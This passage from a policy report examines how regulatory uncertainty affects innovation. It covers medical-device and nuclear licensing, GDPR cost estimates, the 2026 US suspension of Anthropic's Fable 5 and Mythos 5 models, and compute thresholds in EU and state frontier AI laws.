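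Europe has since tightened its rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports until 2026. One newer study it describes models how companies choose which devices to develop. A patent runs from the date of filing, so a longer review leaves a device less time on the market under protection. The study estimates that three extra years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development aimed at the European market by about 13%.

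A government can compensate companies for a slow review, for example with longer patents, without making the review less thorough. Longer patents would mean little to AI developers, who profit mainly from staying ahead of rivals. A firm deadline for the regulator's decision would help them more, and the review could stay thorough as long as officials could still refuse a model if the evidence was not good enough.

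### Nuclear plants and rules that change during construction

Device makers usually learn about new requirements before they build a factory, but the owners of American nuclear plants in the 1970s often learned about them after construction had begun. The owners needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to operate it, and the requirements could change in between. The best-known changes followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

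Such plants cost far more than their owners had planned, but the overrun alone doesn't show what regulation cost. In a hypothetical case, a company expects to build a plant for 100. A new backup system would cost 10 if included in the original design. The regulator demands it halfway through construction, so the company must also spend 12 tearing out and replacing finished work. The job takes an extra year, which adds 4 in interest on the 50 already spent. Wage and material costs rise by 20 for reasons unrelated to safety.

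| Source of the extra cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| The safety system itself | 10 |
| Rework and delay because the rule came late | 16 |
| Wages and materials | 20 |
| Total overrun | 46 |

Regulation accounts for 26 of the 46, but strictness accounts for only 10. If the company had known the rule in advance, it would have paid 16 less for the same safety system. An estimate of the cost of "regulation" that combines the first two rows doesn't show whether the regulator should have asked for less or asked sooner, or whether it could have asked sooner. After an accident, officials know about dangers they didn't know about when construction began.

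Real overruns are harder to divide among their causes. American utilities faced high inflation and interest rates in the same years, and some slowed construction because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Longer construction left more time for the rules to change, so the causes reinforced each other.

France is the usual comparison, because it built many reactors to a few standard designs. Supporters of standardised licensing argue that a regulator can settle most safety questions once for each design, so developers of later plants face fewer surprises. But one national utility also ordered nearly all of France's reactors, and the same suppliers built them repeatedly, which should have saved money under any licensing system. Lower costs in France would therefore not show how much the United States could save by changing its licensing alone. Standardisation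 also carries a safety risk, since a flaw in a shared design may affect every plant that uses it.

An AI developer can run an additional safety test on a finished model fairly cheaply. But if a new rule forbids certain material in the training data, the developer may have to train the model again, much as a builder might have to tear out concrete. This is a reason to give more notice of rules about training than of rules about testing, and to apply training rules only to new training runs unless the danger is severe.

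### The 8% figure for European privacy law

The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to handle Europeans' personal data, and must let people see, correct and delete their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law was strict, and companies had two years' notice of when it would take effect, but they were less sure what some of its requirements meant in practice.

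*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) is the 61-country study that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite. For each industry in each country, Chen, Frey and Presidente calculated the share of output that went to the EU before the law existed. They then compared how companies in more and less exposed industries fared after 2018. Besides the 8% fall in profits, they found a 2% fall in sales. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large ones were mostly unaffected.

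The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), reaches a much milder conclusion. It used data from 31 countries and found no statistically significant effect on profits or sales across the whole sample. Only companies in information and communication technology lost profits, by 2.1%, and their sales did not change. These figures are better estimates of what the GDPR cost than the 8%.

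One particularly important difference between the two versions is which sales they count. The earlier study counted everything an industry sold to the EU, including parts and materials sold to other businesses, which seldom involve personal data. A slowdown in European manufacturing could therefore have looked like an effect of privacy law. The later study counts only sales to consumers and adjusts for economic conditions in the EU. Frey and Presidente still don't insist that the GDPR caused the remaining fall, because exposed companies may differ from others in ways that the data don't show.

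### The cost of the duties and doubt about their meaning

The 2.1% combines what companies paid to comply with any losses from not knowing how to comply. Most of the available evidence suggests that compliance costs were the larger part. Frey and Presidente found that exposed technology companies' one-off expenses rose by about a fifth and their wage bills by about a tenth, while ordinary operating costs hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the companies were buying new data systems and hiring people to run them. Some of the money may have gone to lawyers to work out what the law meant, but company accounts don't list that separately.

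Companies also did not appear to wait for clarity. Profits at firms exposed to the GDPR were already lower in 2017, before enforcement began, probably because the firms were preparing for it. Patents in GDPR-related technologies increased. Companies that bought digital services from Europe also spent more on research, even though their profits fell. This supports the earlier argument that a settled requirement can lead companies to spend on protection sooner.

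It is less clear whether the costs faded as guidance arrived. The estimated effect on profits is no longer statistically significant from 2019 onward, and Frey and Presidente take this as a sign that most of the costs were temporary. But a company buys a new data system only once, so its costs would fall after the first year even if the law had been clear from the start. The test is also weak, because it compares 2019 and later with all earlier years, including 2018, when the law was already in force, and because the data for 2019 and 2020 are thin.

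Investors may have been more sensitive than established companies to uncertainty about the rules. Frey and Presidente cite work by Jia and colleagues, who found that the GDPR reduced venture capital and angel investment in technology companies. A start-up whose product depends on personal data could lose its whole business if regulators interpret a word like "consent" narrowly. But it could also expect lower profits because compliance is expensive, and either problem could reduce investment, so we can't tell them apart from the fall in total investment.

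The timing of a recovery in investment could help show whether it fell because of doubt about the law or because of the duties themselves. Suppose regulators publish guidance that settles how the law applies to online advertising but not to health apps. Investment should recover first in advertising if doubt was the problem, but the guidance would do little for either industry if the problem was the duties. Stern could make this kind of comparison because each FDA document covered particular devices. It is harder with the GDPR because much of the guidance applies to many industries at once.

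Profits and investment also don't measure whether the GDPR protected people's privacy, which it was meant to do. Researchers cited by Frey and Presidente found that websites shared less data with outside companies after the GDPR, which is some evidence that it did. They also found that the market for web technology became more concentrated, so people's data may have gone to fewer companies that each held more of it.

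Data breach notifications are a less reliable measure. European authorities received 121,165 of them in the year to January 2021, 19% more than the year before, but breaches may have become more common or companies may have become more honest about them. Similarly, if a law required AI developers to report safety incidents, reports would probably rise at first even if the models were becoming safer.

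## What AI companies and investors did as the rules changed

Companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR. Frontier AI developers in the United States have had much less warning of new rules, and the government has withdrawn some of those rules before they had much effect. Investment in AI still grew very quickly, so at first sight unpredictable rules do not seem to have harmed the industry.

### Three years of reversals

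The table lists the main changes in US federal policy.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an order on AI safety, which includes government collection of developers' safety-test results. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration puts the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. President Trump takes office and repeals the 2023 order. |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration withdraws the export rule before its main duties begin. |
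| December 2025 | President Trump signs the order against "burdensome" state AI laws. |
| 2 June 2026 | A new order sets up a voluntary scheme for government review of frontier models before release. |
| 5 June 2026 | A national security memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can cut off AI systems they depend on. |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. |
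| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the restriction. |
| 29 September 2026 | AI companies sign a White House accord of voluntary commitments. |

Repealing a rule did not always make the government's behaviour easier to foresee. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the administration withdrew the export rule without replacing it but kept the legal powers behind it. Developers therefore faced the same powers with less guidance about how officials might use them. The government also lost information from the 2023 order's reporting scheme. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the scheme was meant to reveal the kinds of risk that alarmed officials in June 2026.

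The order against state laws did not stop states from regulating. California's frontier safety law took effect in January 2026, a month after the order, and New York's takes effect in 2027 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*).

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. This gave frontier developers little relief, because the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that documentation duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and that the power to enforce the duties on the riskiest ones followed a year later. The delay mattered more to companies that build on those models. A company that had prepared for the original date spent its money early for no legal benefit, and may be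 slower to prepare next time.

### Investment during the reversals

Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and put projected capital spending for 2027 above $1 trillion. (The 2025 figure measures something different, so the two do not give a growth rate.)

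Companies are borrowing more of this money. Reuters (2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown, doubling about every nine months since 2024.

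Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round in May 2026. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power.

Rivalry probably explains much of this growth. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do more of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic would take most steps to slow down only if the whole industry took them too. The theory of pre-emption predicts that a company in that position cannot easily wait for Congress. Such statements are convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but Anthropic's spending is consistent with them.

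Expected returns were also very high. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July 2026. At the July rate, a month of sales is worth about $5.4 billion, so even a short delay is expensive. A company this profitable could build under most plausible safety laws without regretting it, like the data-centre company that could not lose under either bill. However, investors may be overestimating the returns. Graylin and Rosenwasser compare the spending to the "irrational exuberance" of earlier bubbles and consider it a bigger danger to the economy than regulation.

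Up to June 2026, American AI rules were unstable but mild. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis after the June directive, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Repealing the 2023 order was a large political reversal, but it changed developers' costs very little because it removed a duty to share information. The theory predicts little delay in such a case, since firms wait only when the bad outcome would make them regret investing.

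Investors may also have believed that strict rules would not come. The Commerce Department gave them reason to in May 2025, when it announced the repeal of the export rule and said the rule would have stifled American innovation. The June directive should have weakened this belief. Investment did not obviously fall afterwards, but companies had probably already committed most of their 2026 spending, and the government reversed the directive in less than three weeks. Olek Skwarczek of Multiples.vc, an expert quoted by the investment news site Oninvest, thought that a reversed ban would matter little but that permanent oversight from Washington would be a serious risk. The quick reversal could have strengthened investors' belief that the government would not restrict the industry for long.

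Rivalry and high returns are the best explanations for the pace of investment, and mild rules help explain why uncertainty did not slow it more. The available figures cannot show how much each cause contributed to the growth, because the causes moved together.

Uncertainty may also have held back investment even though investment grew. Handley and Limão could detect the effect of the US tariff threat only because Chinese exports grew faster in the industries with more at risk. AI has no such comparison group, since every leading American developer faced the same policy reversals. If investment grew by 60% but would have grown by 70% under settled rules, the published totals would show the boom but not the missing 10 percentage points.

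Uncertainty about future rules could do some harm without reducing a company's total spending. Lenders might charge more, or companies might buy chips early for fear of a limit on purchases. Companies might also spend more on data centres, which have other uses, and less on training runs or on security systems that only a future law would make worthwhile.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged this in court.

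On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

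The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing either model, including those employed by Anthropic. Officials cited a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models available.

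On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it added a safeguard against the reported weakness, and that this safeguard also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) lists further terms, including reporting malicious activity and helping to develop standards for later models.

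The directive was unpredictable for developers. It gave no criteria for satisfying the government, took effect at once, and had no end date. It also covered only one company, although Anthropic said that rival models could do the same things. The settlement left doubts too, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter allowed the controls to return if "circumstances change", according to the news site Noqta. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No statute required that approval, so other developers could not look up how to get it.

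The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### An export law used as a recall power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

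Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's reasoning odd. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The larger legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

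The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers and training another model on them. The essay in the Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would work, because the rules exclude the finished form of ordinary software even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, which would better support blocking dangerous answers than blocking every foreign user. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

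Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, offers a good explanation for the order's strange scope. Officials reportedly wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, and first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily within about ninety minutes. No American law clearly allowed officials to recall an AI model from American users. Export control was the strongest tool they could use immediately, and it works by nationality. Nationality is a very poor filter for dangerous use, since it shuts out a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

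On this account, the lack of a suitable law made the government's action broader and harder to foresee. A law that let officials order a developer to block one dangerous function might have been formally stricter than anything in force in June 2026, but it could have left most uses of Fable 5 unaffected.

### Whether officials had to act quickly

The government had a serious reason to act quickly. If a model can help people break into computer systems and its safeguards fail, attackers may be able to do irreversible damage within days. They would also learn where to look if the government gave weeks of public notice. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the weakness and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting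 software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Christakis argues that European authorities would also have felt pressure to act on such a warning. A fast response can be right even if the alarm later proves false. Suppose a short suspension costs users $300 million, while leaving a real weakness open would cause $10 billion of harm. Officials should suspend the model if they think the chance of a real weakness is above 3%.

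But the same reasoning calls for restoring access once tests show that the risk is lower, and the evidence that emerged gave little reason for alarm. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could reproduce the results that had worried officials. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the decision misleading. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government's decision to lift the controls on both models makes it more plausible. The case for acting within hours is therefore much stronger than the case for a suspension of nearly three weeks.

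Critics disagreed about what the government should have done instead. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that all software has flaws that need fixing and that this flaw was not a national security crisis. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, objected that the government had reviewed the model before launch and then forced it offline within a day of a company's complaint. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

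Some people thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Kahn quotes a security researcher who said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If companies expect candour about risks to attract arbitrary restrictions, they may be more reluctant to speak openly, and regulators may learn about those risks later.

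### What the suspension cost

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurement of the ban's effect on customers. It compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban with 8,908 who used Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5. The main measure was the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the ban, but the margin of error runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero.

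The programmers did not slow down either. Before Fable 5's release, they proposed 4.8 changes a day, compared with 5.0 during the ban and 5.2 after it ended. Most of them had switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

The study is good evidence that programmers with a close substitute lost little. It is weaker evidence of the value of their work, because projects accepted more than 90% of the changes anyway and, in a sample that Hua checked, the people who wrote the changes had approved 95% of the accepted ones. It also leaves out companies that had built Fable 5 into their operations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that some of these companies stopped in the middle of tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might have to keep foreign employees and automated systems away from a controlled model, which would cost them money even after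 access returned.

Many of the programmers did not go back to Fable 5. It accounted for 82.3% of their labelled code changes before the ban and 26.9% in the two weeks after the ban ended. The drop may reflect a loss of trust, but it has other possible causes. The new safeguard blocked harmless coding requests more often, subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 separately after 7 July, and some of the early use was probably curiosity about a new model.

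The June order suspended access on security grounds, but it could also have reduced security by cutting off defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies firms that received an earlier version of Mythos in the spring of 2026. Access led them to publish more information about software flaws, with no detectable drop in quality. Such information helps defenders fix flaws, though attackers can read it too. The order covered only the two newest models, so defenders who could use older ones lost less than this result might suggest.

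The effect on Anthropic's value is much harder to measure because its shares did not yet trade publicly. *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*, from a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a contract tied to the company's expected share price fell 3.7%. The same percentage drop in the $965 billion valuation from its latest funding round would be a loss of about $36 billion. But FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* puts the total value of open contracts at only $8.6 million, and a few traders can move the price in a market that small.

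A forecaster at FutureSearch judged that the ban cut the chance of Anthropic selling shares to the public by late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. The forecaster thought the main effect would be extra questions from the financial regulator about a new kind of risk, rather than weaker demand for the shares. Anthropic published its filing in October. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company named government action as a possible cause of lost revenue. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic invested less.

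Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. The ban could have contributed, but it was in effect only in the second quarter, and a company whose revenue grew sevenfold in seven months will probably slow down at some point.

Rivals quickly took advantage of the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after it and promised customers access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the ban. The marketing certainly was a response, but the companies must have built the models earlier, because a frontier model can't be trained that quickly.

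It is also unclear how many customers left. CEPA claims that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers. The clearest figures show a change that began long before June. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, Chinese open models' share of use rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the leading models in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the Pentagon's announcement that it had moved two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic, but that move also reflects the earlier dispute over military use.

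Governments that fear another ban might pay for national AI models that they would not otherwise need, and this slower effect may matter more. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the ban with American control of satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because the United States might deny them the signal. Similar spending on AI would raise total investment, though much of it would go on duplicating what already exists.

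### Managers, start-ups and abandoned projects

There are few frontier developers, and their decisions are hard to compare. Researchers have learned more about uncertainty and regulation from the many companies that use AI or build smaller systems.

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, ran a randomised experiment with more than a thousand American managers. Those who read about proposed AI regulations before answering questions about their plans attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency than the others, but were less willing to adopt AI. They also wanted to spend more on AI strategy, including ethical issues, and less on training employees or buying AI software.

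Managers in this experiment were randomly assigned to read about regulation or not, so the information caused the difference in their answers. But managers who read about a proposed law learn both that rules may become stricter and that nobody yet knows what they will be, and either could explain the difference. The managers also reported intentions they didn't have to act on, and most would be buying AI rather than developing it. Still, the shift towards ethical planning suggests that expected regulation can increase spending on protection before any law passes. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI, also recommends using the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build their capacity for responsible development.

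Italy's data protection authority suddenly forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass internet restrictions rose. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed companies.

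The Italian programmers had fewer good substitutes than the users of Fable 5, so they lost more. As Hua notes, the Italian case is a comparison between having AI and not having it. Both bans show how customers cope when a government suddenly withdraws a product, but not how developers invest when such a ban is only possible.

European start-ups have described this kind of uncertainty more directly. In 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the appliedAI initiative surveyed 113 AI start-ups for its *AI Act Impact Survey*. About a third expected their systems to count as high-risk, whereas the European Commission had assumed 5–15%. About 16% were considering moving outside the EU or giving up AI development.

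If the Commission was right, many of these start-ups were worried about duties they would never have, and clearer definitions could have reassured them without weakening the rules for high-risk systems. If the start-ups were right, the same definitions would only have confirmed their fears. Start-ups also had a reason to sound alarmed while the law could still change, and those considering a move would not necessarily make one.

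Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in about 40% of these abandonments. They also collected 17 cases from a survey of people who work on AI. In 12 of these the organisation had dropped the project, and in the other five the respondent thought it should have. Legal concerns came up in only one of the 17 cases, compared with 14 for technical problems and nine for shortages of money, skills or other resources.

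The two sources differ because they cover different stages of a project. The database records public controversies, and 85% of the abandoned systems in it had already been in use. Most of the survey projects ended before anyone outside the organisation could complain. The survey is too small to give a reliable percentage, but it suggests that early projects fail mostly for ordinary reasons, and that the law matters more once a system has caused trouble.

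Chappidi and Singh put the cost of complying with AI law and the lack of regulatory guidance in the same category. They therefore count an organisation that drops a project because the law forbids it the same as one that drops a project because the law is unclear. A legislature would have to weaken the rule to save the first project, while a guidance document might be enough to save the second.

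## How fixed numerical triggers perform in AI law

A numerical trigger can make a law clearer without weakening it, because developers can compare their own figures with the statute. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use such triggers for frontier AI. Training compute has so far been a fairly good guide to whether the law applies, but it is becoming less reliable for identifying dangerous models.

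### The lines in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones (Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, 2026). A model below the threshold is not necessarily exempt, because the European Commission can also decide that a model has "high impact capabilities" whatever its training compute (Caputo, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025).

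The three states use two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Anyone who develops one must publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

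AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the statutes themselves show the main differences between the laws.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
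| Main duties above the line | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Safety plan, incident reports within 15 days | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2027 | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2028 | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2029 |
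| Notice before the first duties | One year | Three months | Nine months after the final amendments | Six months for the disclosure statement, 18 for the plan and audit |

### Counting the compute of one model

A developer can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.)

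Caputo reports that leading models used around 15 trillion tokens as of early 2025. A model with 400 billion parameters and that much data would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is well above the EU's threshold but only about a third of the way to the states' threshold. Trained on the same data, a model would cross the EU's threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the states' at about 1.1 trillion.

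### Whether a developer can know in advance

Most developers can easily tell whether they will cross a threshold because they choose the model's size and the amount of data before training starts. The company in the example would have to make its model almost three times larger to cross the states' threshold by accident.

Developers close to the threshold have more trouble predicting whether the law will apply to them. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, along with the original training run toward the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry estimates that this later training takes 10–20% of a model's total training compute, and expect the share to grow. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens,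 which takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model stays below the threshold if later training makes up 5% of the total, but at 20% the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The developer might not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until months after the original run.

California's law partly deals with this by covering anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer with a firm plan therefore knows from the first day of training whether the law covers it, but one that decides midway to use that much compute comes under the law at that point.

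Some questions about counting remain open. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If failures forced the developer to repeat an eighth of the trillion-parameter run, its chips would perform just over 10²⁶ operations, though only 9 × 10²⁵ of them would contribute to the finished model. An agency could answer these questions in a few pages of guidance.

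New York's financial regulator could do so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it has broad power to make rules under the state's frontier AI law. But if each state answers separately, a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another, even though the statutes use almost the same words.

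Crossing the revenue threshold is easier to foresee. A company knows by 1 January whether its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million, and it can forecast the figure months ahead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives a newly covered company at least 90 days before its audit duty begins.

### A stable number in an unstable law

A developer may know that it will be above a law's threshold and still not know what the law will require. The threshold can also change quickly, as it did in New York. The bill that passed the legislature covered companies that spent more than $100 million a year on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in March 2026 they replaced the spending test with the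 $500 million revenue test. A company that spent heavily on compute but sold little could have been subject to the main duties under the December version but not under the March one.

In California, the number stayed the same while legislators and the governor reconsidered the duties. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns, partly by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards and an emergency power to shut systems down.

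Developers won a milder law, but 14 months after signing it, the governor proposed a much stricter one. This is only a proposal, but it fits the argument that mild rules may not last when a technology is becoming more dangerous. It also means that developers can't rely on a fixed threshold to predict their costs.

### Why training compute is a weaker guide to danger

Legislators chose training compute as a trigger when developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs, and researchers could roughly predict a model's performance from the amount of compute and data. But nobody had found that models became dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order used that figure before any model on the market had reached it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

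The link between training compute and capability has since weakened, partly because models can now use more compute when answering questions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. It did much better than other leading models in mathematics and coding, and improved further when it spent longer reasoning. The compute it used to answer questions didn't count as training compute. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

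A compute threshold can also miss the danger added by reinforcement learning, even when the law counts the compute used for it. If an extra 10% of compute makes a model far better at finding software flaws, the model may become much more dangerous with little change in its official compute total.

Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one and gains much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered some distilled models, but the March amendments removed this provision. A company could therefore have to publish a risk assessment for a large model but not for a small one that can do many of the same things.

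Finally, developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026 would then take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, so a developer could train an equally dangerous model that year and be far below the states' threshold.

A threshold can miss dangerous models, but it can also catch too many harmless ones as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025. The first model above the states' threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above the states' threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

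LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* warns that a fixed numerical trigger can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. By 2030, a law could cover a hundred ordinary chatbots and still miss a small, specialised model that helps people break into computer systems.

However, the growing number of models makes the problem for the state laws look larger than it is. One company may release ten of the 200 models but needs only one safety plan, and companies below the revenue threshold have few duties. Compute thresholds are also still likely to cover the leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold legislators set today. The thresholds are more likely to miss small models and companies slightly behind the leaders.

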